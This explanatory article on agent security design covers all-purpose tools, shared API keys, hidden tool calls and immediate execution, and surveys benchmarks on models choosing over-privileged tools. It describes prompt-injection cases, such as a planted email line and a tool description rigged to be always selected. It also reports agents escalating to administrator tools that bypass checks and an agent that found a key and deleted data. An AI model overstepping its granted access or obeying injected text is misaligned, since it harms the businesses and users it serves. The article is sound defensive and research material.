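# Four design mistakes in deployed AI agents: all-purpose tools, shared API keys, hidden tool calls, and no line between proposing and executing

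## How an agent acts, and four ways its design goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It picks an action, receives the result as text, and picks again until it has finished the task. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, prepare invoices and search databases. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions on other systems, so how much damage an agent can do depends heavily on how engineers build the harness.

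Engineers commonly make four mistakes in that software. They give an agent one tool that can do almost anything. They let several agents share one long-lived API key. They leave some of the agent's actions out of what users see and what the logs record. And they let the harness carry out each action as soon as the model outputs the request, with no separate step for checking it.

None of this matters much for a chatbot. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a model that only emits text may misinform its reader, while an application that connects the same model to files, email or a database can turn the same faulty text into an effect on the outside world.

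### One action from start to finish

An invented company runs booking software for 200 hotels, which are its customers. The software has an internal API (application programming interface), the set of requests it accepts from other programs. The API has 12 operations. Three agents use it, and each needs only a few of those operations.

| Agent | Operations it needs | Hotels it needs |
|---|---|---|
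| Support | find a booking, change its dates, cancel it, email the guest | one at a time |
| Billing | read an invoice, record a payment, issue a refund | one at a time |
| Reporting | read occupancy, read revenue | all 200 |

No agent needs the other three operations, which add a user, change the bank account that receives a hotel's money, and delete a hotel's records.

Now a guest writes to the support agent and asks to move booking 4417 to 12 June. The harness sends the model the developer's instructions, the guest's message and a list of tools. A tool is an operation that the harness offers the model, with a name, a description and a list of parameters. The model answers with a line of text in an agreed format:

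```
{"tool": "change_dates", "booking": 4417, "arrival": "2027-06-12"}
```

This is a tool call. Nothing has happened yet in the booking system, and if the harness threw the line away, nothing would.

The harness checks the line. A minimal check confirms that the tool exists and the arguments have the right form. Stricter designs also compare the call with a written policy. IBM's *MCP Architecture Patterns & Anti-Patterns* describes a gateway that passes each request, together with the agent's identity, to a policy engine, which returns allow, deny, or require approval. The gateway forwards the request only if the policy allows it or a person approves it.

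Next the harness adds a credential, usually a secret string, to the request. The credential shows the booking system that the sender has permission to make the request. A credential's scope is the set of operations and data it permits. The model doesn't need to see the credential, and in a sound design it never does, because the harness adds it after the model has finished writing.

The booking system checks the credential, changes the dates and returns a result. The harness adds that result to the text so far and calls the model again. The model now writes a confirmation to the guest without calling a tool, so the loop ends. A longer task may repeat the loop dozens of times. A trace is the ordered record of all the tool calls, with the arguments, result and time of each one and the identity behind it.

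Many harnesses find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed with open-source programmers. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) describes how an application such as a coding assistant connects to one or more MCP servers, requests a list of each server's tools, and then calls them with arguments. The protocol sets the format of this exchange, but whoever builds and installs a server still has to choose how much each tool can do and which credential it uses.

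Developers can also write limits into the model's instructions, for instance that it must never cancel a booking without asking the guest. A capable model will usually comply, but the harness does not enforce the instruction. If the model outputs a cancellation anyway, the harness runs it. The Coalition for Secure AI lists "overreliance on the LLM" (large language model) as a separate threat, meaning that developers build overly permissive tools and trust the model to use them safely. It warns that models make errors of judgment, that attackers can manipulate them, and that somebody may later keep the tools but replace the model with a weaker one that lacks the same safeguards.

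### What the tool and the credential each permit

A simple rule follows from this sequence. Through any one tool, an agent can do only what both the tool and the credential permit. Write *T* for the set of actions that the tool's arguments can express and *C* for the set of actions that the credential behind it permits. The agent can then do at most

*T* ∩ *C*,

the actions that belong to both sets. An agent with several tools can do whatever any of them allows, so its total reach is the union

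(*T*₁ ∩ *C*₁) ∪ (*T*₂ ∩ *C*₂) ∪ …

Reach here means everything the agent could read or change, whether or not it ever does. The industry calls this the "blast radius". The formula gives only an upper limit, because the booking system may have its own rules that reduce the agent's reach further, such as refusing a refund larger than the original payment.

If the support agent has the `change_dates` tool but its key permits only reading, the booking system will reject the change. If the key permits all 12 operations but the tool can only look up bookings, the agent still can't do anything else through that tool.

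*T* has to be the set of requests that the tool actually accepts, which may be larger than its description suggests. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks, gives the example of a tool meant to run one particular shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) that fails to block other commands. The engineer who wrote the tool believes that *T* has one member, but it contains nearly everything the computer can do.

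Either a tool's limits or its credential's limits are enough while they hold, but it helps to have both because they fail for different reasons. A tool's limits fail when its code has a flaw, and a credential's limits fail when someone issues it with too wide a scope. OWASP recommends narrowing both and having the system that receives the request do the final check. An agent that recommends products, for example, would use a database account that can read only the products table and can't change any records.

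This rule does not hold if another tool lets the agent read the credential, because then only the credential's permissions limit what the agent can do. A key is a string of characters, and any program that has it can attach it to any request. Suppose the support agent also has a tool for running shell commands, and the booking key is in a file on the same machine. The agent can open the file, copy the key and send its own requests to the booking system. The narrow parameters of `change_dates` no longer limit the agent, and the bound grows from *T* ∩ *C* to *C*. The agent that deleted data at the software company PocketOS had found its key in a file. To prevent this, IBM's *Architecting secure enterprise AI agents with MCP* (2025) recommends keeping credentials in a dedicated secret manager and blocking the agent's working environment from direct access to secrets, logs and the host machine's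 files.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Security engineers worked out the ideas behind this rule decades before language models existed. The best known is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", on a page that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, a set of course slides. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, which fits agents well, since much of what goes wrong with them involves no attacker. They added that when someone has misused a privilege, investigators need to examine only the few programs that held it.

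By this standard the reporting agent should hold two read permissions. A key that also lets it issue refunds adds nothing to its reports.

The other idea concerns programs that act for someone else. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates other programs) had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the debugging output replaced the billing data.

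A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had "authority stemming from two sources", its user and its own licence, and no way to keep the two apart. He observes that the code that wrote the output was correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission.

Both points apply to the booking company. Suppose the support agent's key covers all 200 hotels, and a guest of one hotel supplies the number of a booking at another. Because the key is valid, the booking system cancels the stranger's stay. This can happen even if the cancellation tool's code has no faults, because the tool was safe with a key for one hotel and became unsafe when someone widened the key's access. OWASP recommends carrying out each action in the user's context, with the minimum privileges the action needs,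 so that the agent never adds authority the user doesn't have.

### A mistake, an injected instruction, a stolen key

Harm can start with the model's own mistake. It may misread a request, invent a booking number, or choose the wrong one of two similar tools. For example, a guest may ask to cancel one night, and the model cancels the whole booking.

It can also start with prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page, email or file that the model takes as an instruction. (Security writers often use the term for instructions that a user types in directly as well, and call the planted kind "indirect".) A guest's email might contain, below the signature, a line telling the agent to forward every booking for next week to an outside address. This can work because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, as Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo explains in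 an interview with ReversingLabs. Database programmers solved a similar problem with queries that keep commands and data apart, but no equivalent exists for language models, so each defence makes a successful injection less likely but can't rule it out. The Coalition for Secure AI cites a demonstration with the database service Supabase, in which researchers showed that text in a support ticket could lead a coding assistant to expose private tables, because the assistant had direct access to the database through an MCP server.

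OWASP now advises designers to assume that the model will eventually accept an injected hostile instruction, and to limit what it is allowed to do when that happens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

Finally, someone can steal the key from a code repository, a log file or an employee's laptop. Mistaken and injected calls both pass through the harness, so the tool's limits still apply to them. A thief sends requests straight to the booking system, bypassing the harness and the tools, policy check and approval screen it contains. The main limits left are then the credential's scope and lifetime, and the agent's trace will contain no sign of the theft.

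### The four mistakes in one company

Suppose the booking company makes all four mistakes. It gives every agent one all-purpose tool, `call_api`, instead of a few specific ones. The tool accepts any request to the booking system, so the reporting agent can request a deletion as easily as a revenue query. All three agents send the same static API key, a secret string that lets whoever holds it perform all 12 operations on all 200 hotels until someone revokes it. A guest asks the support agent to change the dates of one booking, and the agent also cancels another by mistake. The cancellation is a hidden tool call because the guest reads only that the dates have changed and the log has no entry for it. The harness issues a refund as soon as the billing agent's model emits the call, so there is no proposal, meaning a stored description of the refund that a person or a program could compare with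 the invoice first.

The all-purpose tool and the shared key enlarge the agent's reach. The tool removes the limit on *T* and the key removes the limit on *C*, so together they let each agent perform every operation on every hotel. Hidden calls remove the chance to notice a bad action, and immediate execution removes the chance to stop it, but neither changes the agent's reach. A company could therefore log everything and still have a reporting agent that can delete a hotel's records, or narrow every key and still pay out wrong refunds that nobody sees.

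### Where the warnings come from

OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output cause damaging actions, regardless of why the model produced that output. OWASP names three root causes. Excessive functionality means that tools can do more than the job needs. The all-purpose tool is an extreme case, and OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, such as a general shell, where possible. Excessive permissions includes keys with too wide a scope, though OWASP gives less attention to several agents sharing one key or to how long a key should stay valid. Excessive autonomy is the failure to verify and approve high-impact actions before they happen. None of the three causes corresponds to hidden tool calls. OWASP lists logging and monitoring separately, as measures that can limit the damage but do not prevent excessive agency,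 which seems right because logging an action does not stop it.

The 2026 edition of OWASP's list, released in August, moved excessive agency from sixth place to third. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the root causes are unchanged and the recommended measures nearly so. OWASP also drew on incident records for the first time. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. This data made up only a quarter of the weighting, and a vote among practitioners made up the rest. Third place therefore mostly reflects what practitioners worry about, with some support from the incident records. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls excessive agency the risk on which expert opinion and incident data agree most clearly. Citadelo instead says this of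 the disclosure of sensitive information.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that restricting agents for safety also restricts their ability to find and repair their own security gaps. He expects companies to respond with more gates and approval steps, but thinks they would do better to detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. His objection has some force against requiring approval for everything, but much less against narrow credentials. Giving a reporting agent a key that can also change a hotel's bank account does not make the agent better at repairing security gaps.

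Practitioner guides cover similar ground with more engineering detail. IBM's guide of October 2025, which Anthropic verified, recommends small, focused tools over "kitchen-sink" ones, unique credentials for each agent, audit trails that include tool calls and their side effects, and approval for high-risk writes. It therefore touches on all four mistakes, but in long checklists that also cover container settings and release procedures. Its advice is based on IBM's experience with clients rather than on experiments. IBM's separate catalogue of MCP anti-patterns divides the subject differently. It includes overly broad scopes and unguarded write tools, but also session hijacking and showing a model more than a hundred tools at once.

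No standard document appears to group exactly these four mistakes, and the grouping has no identifiable author. Each mistake has its own literature, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

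## One tool that does everything

An all-purpose tool is one whose arguments can express almost any operation on the system behind it. Engineers usually build one because they already have a database or an API, and giving the model access to all of it is less work than deciding which operations the agent needs and writing a tool for each.

### The forms it takes

The simplest all-purpose tool is an interpreter, which executes whatever text it is given. `run_sql(query)` accepts any statement in SQL, the language of most databases, and a shell tool accepts any command. Such tools are ordinary enough to appear in the current MCP specification, where Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses one called `execute_sql` to illustrate a feature for routing requests. Its `query` argument can be any text.

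A generic API caller sends whatever request the model writes. The booking company's `call_api` works this way, and so does `odata_create(entity_set, payload)`, an example in IBM's guidance for developers. OData is a standard for reading and writing business data over the web. The model names a type of record and supplies its contents, so this single tool might create a purchase order, a supplier or a user account. IBM recommends `create_purchase_order(vendor_id, items, delivery_date)` instead.

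An all-purpose tool can also look narrow. `manage_booking(action, id, data)` sounds like it does one job, but `action` may be `find`, `change_dates`, `cancel` or `email_guest`. The problem is less severe than with an interpreter, because the developer chose the actions and the model can't add to them. Still, software that checks only the tool's name can't distinguish a lookup from a cancellation.

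### The same operations as narrow tools

An MCP server describes each tool's arguments in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the form that a piece of data must have. The definition of `call_api` might read:

```
{
  "name": "call_api",
  "description": "Send any request to the booking system",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "method": { "type": "string" },
      "path":   { "type": "string" },
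      "body":   { "type": "object" }
    },
    "required": ["method", "path"]
  }
}
```

The model has to supply a method (GET to read, DELETE to delete) and a path such as `/hotels/17`. Both are free text, and the body can contain anything. Two narrow tools for the same company might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "get_booking",
  "description": "Read one booking",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
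    "properties": {
      "id": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
    },
    "required": ["id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}

{
  "name": "propose_refund",
  "description": "Store a refund proposal for review",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "id":     { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
      "amount": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1,
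                  "maximum": 50000 }
    },
    "required": ["id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false,
                   "destructiveHint": false }
}
```

`get_booking(id)` accepts only a single positive whole number. `propose_refund(id, amount)` takes an invoice number and an amount in cents, up to 500 euros. It stores the proposal but does not pay the refund.

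The company's agents need nine operations between them, so nine tools of this kind would be enough. The three operations that no agent needs, such as deleting a hotel's records, would have no tool and would no longer be in *T*, the set of actions that the tools can express.

A schema can't check whether a refund exceeds the original payment, which depends on the invoice, or whether booking 4417 belongs to the right hotel, which depends on who is asking. The tool's own code has to test both on every call. Similarly, the Model Context Protocol specification describes an identifier that a model carries from one call to the next, such as a shopping basket number, as "a name, not a capability", and says the server should check the caller's authorization each time.

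### What the single tool gives up

The most obvious loss is simple permission rules. With separate tools, a few lines of code can enforce "the billing agent may propose refunds and the reporting agent may not" by checking the names of the agent and the tool. An MCP server can even return a different list of tools depending on the caller's authorization, so that the refund tool never appears in the reporting agent's list. With `call_api`, every agent has the same tool, so a rule has to interpret the method and path of each call.

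How hard that is depends on the form of the tool. For `manage_booking`, the harness can read the `action` argument and apply a different rule to each value. For `call_api`, it can match paths against a list, if someone updates the list as the API changes. SQL is much harder, because in many databases a statement that begins with `SELECT`, the command for reading, can call a stored function that changes data. If an engineer permitted only `SELECT` statements, `SELECT cancel_booking(4417)` would pass the check and cancel the booking. A dependable rule would have to account for the statement and everything it calls, so a read-only database account is simpler and safer.

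A generic tool also removes checks on arguments. The schema of `propose_refund` rejects a negative amount, a missing invoice number or a refund of 12,000 euros before the request leaves the MCP server. `call_api` accepts all of these as a valid `body`, which leaves the booking system to catch them. IBM sees this as a matter of reliability as well as security. A model with a generic tool has to infer from the database's structure which combinations of fields make sense, and its call may run without an error but do the wrong thing.

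An all-purpose tool also makes it hard to set useful rate limits, which MCP requires servers to impose on tool calls. A support agent might reasonably look up 500 bookings in an hour, but more than 20 refund proposals in that time would suggest a fault. With separate tools, the company can set a limit for each. With only `call_api`, a limit of 500 calls an hour would permit 500 refunds, and a limit of 20 would stop the agent from working.

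An all-purpose tool also makes log entries harder to read. An auditor who sees `propose_refund id=88213 amount=12000` knows what the agent attempted. A log that records only tool names would show `call_api` both for querying revenue and for deleting a hotel. The same problem affects network equipment between the agent and the server. In the `execute_sql` example, MCP copies the `region` argument into the request's header, where a gateway can read it without opening the message. The SQL stays in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can't distinguish a query from a deletion.

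Narrow tools also have drawbacks. Somebody has to write and maintain them, and IBM warns that models choose less accurately from very long lists of tools. The booking company avoids the second problem by giving each agent only its own tools, four at most.

### Why MCP's labels don't fit a mixed tool

MCP has a set of risk labels, which it calls annotations. In a March blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describe four yes-or-no hints:

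| Hint | Meaning when true | If the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may destroy something, not just add | true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating the same call is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | it deals with outside entities, such as web pages | true |

By default, a tool without labels counts as destructive. The application that connects to the server can use the labels to skip the confirmation dialog for read-only tools and show a warning before destructive ones.

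The developer attaches these labels to the tool's definition, before any call is made, so `manage_booking` has to carry the same value for lookups and cancellations. The Model Context Protocol's reference for C# programmers defines `destructiveHint` as true if the tool *can* perform destructive updates, so the accurate label is "destructive". An application that acts on that label will ask the user to confirm every lookup, and a user who has clicked through forty harmless confirmations will probably click through the next one too. If the developer marks the tool read-only instead, the application may run cancellations without asking. The charter of a Model Context Protocol interest group lists labels that could vary at run time among the ideas the group will consider.

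A setting that switches off writes also fails if one tool handles both reading and writing, because there is no separate write tool to disable. GitHub offers such a setting, a read-only mode that about 17% of users enable, according to the maintainers' post.

Many servers have no labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains (2026)* sampled 195 working servers from MCP's public registry, with 2,766 tools, and found no labels on 58.8% of the tools. Developers labelled either every tool on a server (72 servers) or none (122). Where labels exist, they usually distinguish between tools. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail (2026)*, a census of 98,291 tools on remote servers in the same registry, reports that 76.7% of the labelled servers with several tools used more than one combination of labels. It also found that 52.8% of all tools had both `readOnlyHint: true` and a `destructiveHint`,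 which has no meaning on a tool that changes nothing. Excluding one dominant publisher, the share is 26.0%.

Even an accurate label doesn't restrict what a tool can do. Whoever built the server writes the label, so a hostile developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. An honest developer can also get the label wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers (2026)* deals with tools whose descriptions don't match their code, and recommends that applications check for mismatches before offering a tool to the model. *When Neither Side Confirms (2026)* points out that a correct label protects a user only if the application asks for confirmation because of it.

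The maintainers say their own labels "aren't enforcement." To guarantee that a tool can't send data out, they recommend network controls or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code). For the booking company, the equivalent is a key that doesn't permit deletion.

### Does a model pick the narrow tool when it has both?

If a company adds narrow tools but keeps the all-purpose one for unforeseen requests, the agent can still do everything it could before. The narrow tools help only when the model uses them.

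*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured that choice with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any one of the six can complete the task alone. To enrol a student in a biology course, for instance, the model can submit the enrolment through the adviser's system or use an administrator's tool that skips the usual checks. Each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error on the first call and works on the second, while the powerful tools work on the first call. The model has five turns, and the study measures the share of tasks in which it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

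Six of the eleven models overreached in more than 30% of tasks, and the small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, but even their rates varied by subject. GPT-5.2 overreached in 3.1% of healthcare tasks and 17.7% of media tasks.

Agents mostly turned to powerful tools after ordinary ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but did so in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in another 35 after trying two. In the enrolment task, the adviser's system returned an error that ended "Please retry the request", and the small model Qwen3-4B called the administrator's tool instead of retrying.

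The measure is lenient, though, because it doesn't count a model that tries each ordinary tool once and then switches to a powerful one, even when a second try would have worked. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same 544 tasks on eight models and also counted every use of a powerful tool. This broader count raised the rate from 18.0% to 87.3% for Kimi K2.5, from 5.7% to 16.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 1.5% to 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

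The benchmark is also harsh because every ordinary tool fails at first, which would be unusual in a working system. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the failures, two Qwen3 models that had escalated early in 56.6% and 63.4% of tasks used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1%. This result suggests that a company should expect overreach mainly during outages, though they ran the check only on the three smaller models.

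#### Why models choose too high

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, used no failures at all and still found far more overreach. They sorted tools for email, online shopping and files into five levels of privilege:

| Level | What the tools do | Example from email |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | observe metadata | count the messages in a folder |
| 1 | read content | retrieve one message |
| 2 | make reversible changes | move a message |
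| 3 | carry out one irreversible action | send an email |
| 4 | act in bulk or as an administrator | clean up a whole mailbox |

The same levels apply to "skills", written instructions that tell an agent how to do one kind of task and where its limits are. The models saw ordinary descriptions without the levels, and were not told to prefer the least powerful option. In one test, each of ten models chose a skill for each of 600 requests. In the other, each model received a skill and had to choose tools for 1,543 requests without exceeding the skill's limits. The models named their choices but did not run them.

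Depending on the model, 35.5% to 52.7% of skill choices failed, mostly because the skill was more powerful than necessary. In the tool test, models went beyond the reference set of tools in 43.8% to 61.2% of requests. Wording and convenience had a large effect. Gemini 3 Flash failed on 4.5% of plain requests but 97.8% of those where a broader tool needed fewer arguments.

Li and colleagues examined failed cases and found three reasons models chose tools with more access than they needed. Models prefer tools that need fewer arguments. One model, asked how many unread emails there were, called `inbox_summary()`, which takes none, although `count_in_folder(folder, account)` would have answered the question with less access. Models also treat a request with several targets as a reason to search everything. When a user wanted emails containing "budget" from two folders, GPT-5.4 searched all folders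 and accounts at once instead of making two narrow searches. Finally, models choose a tool with more access to get an optional feature, such as a "high priority" flag that the narrower sending tool lacks.

An all-purpose tool can have all of these attractions. `run_sql` takes a single argument, handles any number of bookings in one call and isn't missing any features. But the evidence for this is indirect, because most of the powerful tools in both benchmarks do one job with too much authority, and few are open interpreters.

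*FORTIS* probably overstates its failure rates. Its tool test counts any tool outside the reference set as overreach, even one with the same or a lower privilege level. On shopping requests, none of the ten models matched the reference set exactly more than 2.2% of the time, which may be due as much to the reference sets as to the models. Two of the researchers reviewed 200 requests from the whole benchmark and agreed on 193, but their agreement doesn't show whether other tool choices would have been equally safe. The priority flag is also a debatable case, since the user had asked for it and only the more powerful tool could provide it.

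Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 2.6% of ToolPrivBench tasks and in 56.0% of *FORTIS* tool requests. Differences in scoring explain part of the gap, and differences in the tool descriptions probably explain more. In ToolPrivBench, a powerful tool's description often mentions what it bypasses, such as validation or an approval step, which can alert a careful model to the risk. *FORTIS* describes broad tools as convenient. A company's own `call_api` tool is also likely to have a description without such warnings, so a low overreach rate on ToolPrivBench is weak evidence that a model will avoid that tool.

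None of these figures measures harm. An agent that uses an administrator's tool to enrol the right student in the right course has taken a needless risk but caused no loss. The studies count such choices in simulations and don't estimate how often they lead to deleted data or lost money in deployed systems. Newer models may also choose differently.

#### Telling the model which tool is powerful

If models overreach partly because they don't notice how powerful a tool is, labeling the tools might help. Parkinson and colleagues added a note to every tool description in ToolPrivBench, such as "[Privilege: administer, cost 8/10]". Separately, they tested an instruction to use the minimum permissions and, after a failure, to retry or try other tools at the same level before using a more powerful one. For the five larger models, the table gives the percentage of tasks in which the model used a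 powerful tool early, then the percentage in which it used one at all.

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 / 7.9 | 1.1 / 5.9 | 0.7 / 2.0 | 0.9 / 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 16.0 | 2.4 / 9.7 | 1.5 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 / 87.3 | 5.5 / 76.5 | 3.9 / 69.1 | 1.7 / 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 / 62.9 | 5.7 / 71.3 | 5.0 / 67.3 | 0.9 / 51.3 |
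| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 / 77.2 | 19.1 / 73.0 | 9.9 / 53.5 | 2.9 / 39.3 |

Labels alone mostly delayed escalation. They halved Qwen3.5-397B's early escalations but hardly reduced its total use of powerful tools. In one task, publishing an article, the model without labels tried one ordinary tool and then escalated to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once and then called the same powerful tool. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked. Because the instruction also advises retrying, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement comes from considering privilege and how much from persistence.

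The content of the labels mattered. Control notes in the same format, which gave each tool's typical response time, did not reduce early escalation on any of the eight models and raised it by 12.1 points on DeepSeek-v3.2. The test conditions also somewhat favored the labels, because their costs perfectly separated ordinary tools from powerful ones in every task, and a real company's labels may not do that. Each condition ran only once.

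Restraint also leaves work unfinished. With neither aid, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That is a safe way to fail, but it doesn't help a guest who needs a new booking date. The instruction raised completion to 32.0%.

Training can also reduce overreach, but general safety training doesn't reliably do so. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its overreach on ToolPrivBench rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege cut Qwen3-8B's overreach from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

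That still leaves more than a quarter of the tasks. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as a low-effort addition to enforcement, and Li and colleagues conclude that software outside the model has to enforce the limits. The booking company can take two steps that don't depend on the model's judgment. First, its harness can retry a temporary error on a read such as `get_booking` before the error reaches the model, which removes the most common trigger in ToolPrivBench. (Retrying a payment automatically is riskier, because the first attempt may have gone through.) Second, the company can remove `call_api` from the agents' tool lists. IBM recommends keeping this kind of generic tool internal, so that the code of `get_booking` and `propose_refund` calls it but it stays hidden from the model.

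## When a general tool is the better design

The booking company loses little by removing `call_api`, because its agents need only nine operations. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, has an API with more than 2,500. That is too many for a model to handle as separate tools, and engineers couldn't foresee every combination of operations that customers will want. Since late 2025, several companies have argued that agents work better with a few general tools, and tests from 2026 partly support this claim.

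### What a long list of tools costs

By default, a harness sends every tool's definition to the model with each request. The definitions take up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that the definitions of 58 tools from five servers use about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything.

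Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, gave an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, the same ten simulated business tasks with 42, 200 and 2,000 tools. With 42 tools, the model completed nine tasks and used about 16,000 tokens per task. With 200, it completed eight and used about 148,000. With 2,000, the tool definitions no longer fitted in the context window, and it completed none. Ten tasks are too few to show a small loss of accuracy, such as the drop from nine to eight.

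A long list of tools also makes wrong choices more likely. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Similarity between tools may matter more than their number. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by only 2.3% on average across 14 models when unrelated tools brought the list to 128.

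Narrow tools can also force long series of calls. Suppose someone at the booking company asks which hotels have lost the most occupancy since last June. With `read_occupancy(hotel, month)`, the reporting agent needs 400 calls, two for each hotel, and the model has to compare the 400 results by reading them. Patel and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 began to skip calls when a task needed more than about 70 at once.

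Calls that depend on each other are harder still. Sam Partee of Arcade, which builds tools for agents, claims in the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Tool Abstraction Problem* that six or more calls in sequence fail over half the time. Partee doesn't name the benchmarks, and the claim looks too pessimistic for recent models. Patel and colleagues tested series of 2 to 20 calls, and 12 of their 14 models got more than 80% of them right, although most of the series had fewer than six calls.

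One remedy is to keep the narrow tools but let the model search for them and load only the definitions it needs. By Anthropic's own figures, this raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 79.5% to 88.1% in internal tests with large tool collections. But shortening the list that a model sees doesn't limit what the agent can do. Rai planted a tool and wrote in its description that it should be selected for every task, and a language model that chose tools for the agent offered the planted tool in all 39 tasks.

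### Letting the model write a script

Another remedy is code execution. The harness turns each tool into a function and gives the model a single tool that runs programs. The model writes a short program that calls the functions, and sees only what the program prints. For the question about occupancy, it might write:

```
drops = []
for hotel in range(1, 201):
    before = read_occupancy(hotel, "2026-06")
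    now = read_occupancy(hotel, "2027-06")
    drops.append((before - now, hotel))
print(sorted(drops, reverse=True)[:10])
```

The 400 calls still happen, but only ten results reach the model, and a log of the model's own tool calls would show just one call.

People who recommend this method often quote a 98.7% reduction in token use, a figure from Anthropic's November 2025 blog post *Code execution with MCP*. In the post's example, an agent copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer record. Anthropic says that loading only the necessary tool definitions cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000. The post names no model or test set and gives no success rate, so the figure illustrates how much space definitions can take up rather than measuring a reduction across real tasks.

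Cloudflare's "Code Mode" works the same way. Varda and Pai's *Code Mode* introduced it in September 2025 without figures, and argued that models write code better than tool calls because they have seen far more real code in training. In a later post, also called *Code Mode*, Carey reports that two tools, `search()` and `execute()`, give access to Cloudflare's whole API in about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million for separate tools. These figures are also the company's own, and they measure the size of the tool definitions, not the tokens an agent uses to finish a task.

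Savings on whole tasks are smaller but still large. Anthropic reports 37% fewer tokens on complex research tasks. Rai compared scripts with ordinary tool calls on 119 simulated tasks, using 42 tools and three open models:

| Model | Tasks completed, ordinary calls | Tasks completed, scripts | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 84% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 70% |
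| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 90% |

Gemma's small gain in completed tasks could be due to chance. The results also depended on notes describing the form of data each function returns. Without them, Gemma completed 66.4% of tasks and Nemotron 16.0%, both lower than with ordinary calls. Rai wrote the notes by hand and built the tasks, so real servers may give different results.

Patel and colleagues found that 11 of their 14 models did at least as well with scripts, and that the advantage grew to 18.8 points on series of 12 or more calls. Three older OpenAI models did 20 to 27 points worse with scripts because the way they wrote line breaks crashed their programs. The functions in this test returned no real data, so the test measured whether models could write the right calls, not whether they could handle the results. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi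 and colleagues (2026) used working servers and found that scripts gave similar quality in most cases and used fewer tokens and less time. Scripts did worse on some tasks that involved three servers, because the model had to plan every branch before it had seen any results.

This kind of code execution doesn't have to give an agent more access. If the script can reach outside its environment only through the functions, it can do only what the narrow tools already allowed. But it can make calls much faster, so a rate limit has to count function calls, not scripts.

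### Replacing the tools with a shell

Some companies have replaced most of their agents' tools with a shell. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes an internal agent that answers employees' questions about company data. The old version had 17 tools, including ones for searching the database's structure and planning queries. The new version had two, `ExecuteSQL` and a shell for reading documentation files. The old agent answered four of five test questions correctly, and the new one answered all five. The average time fell from 275 to 77 seconds, and token use fell by 37%.

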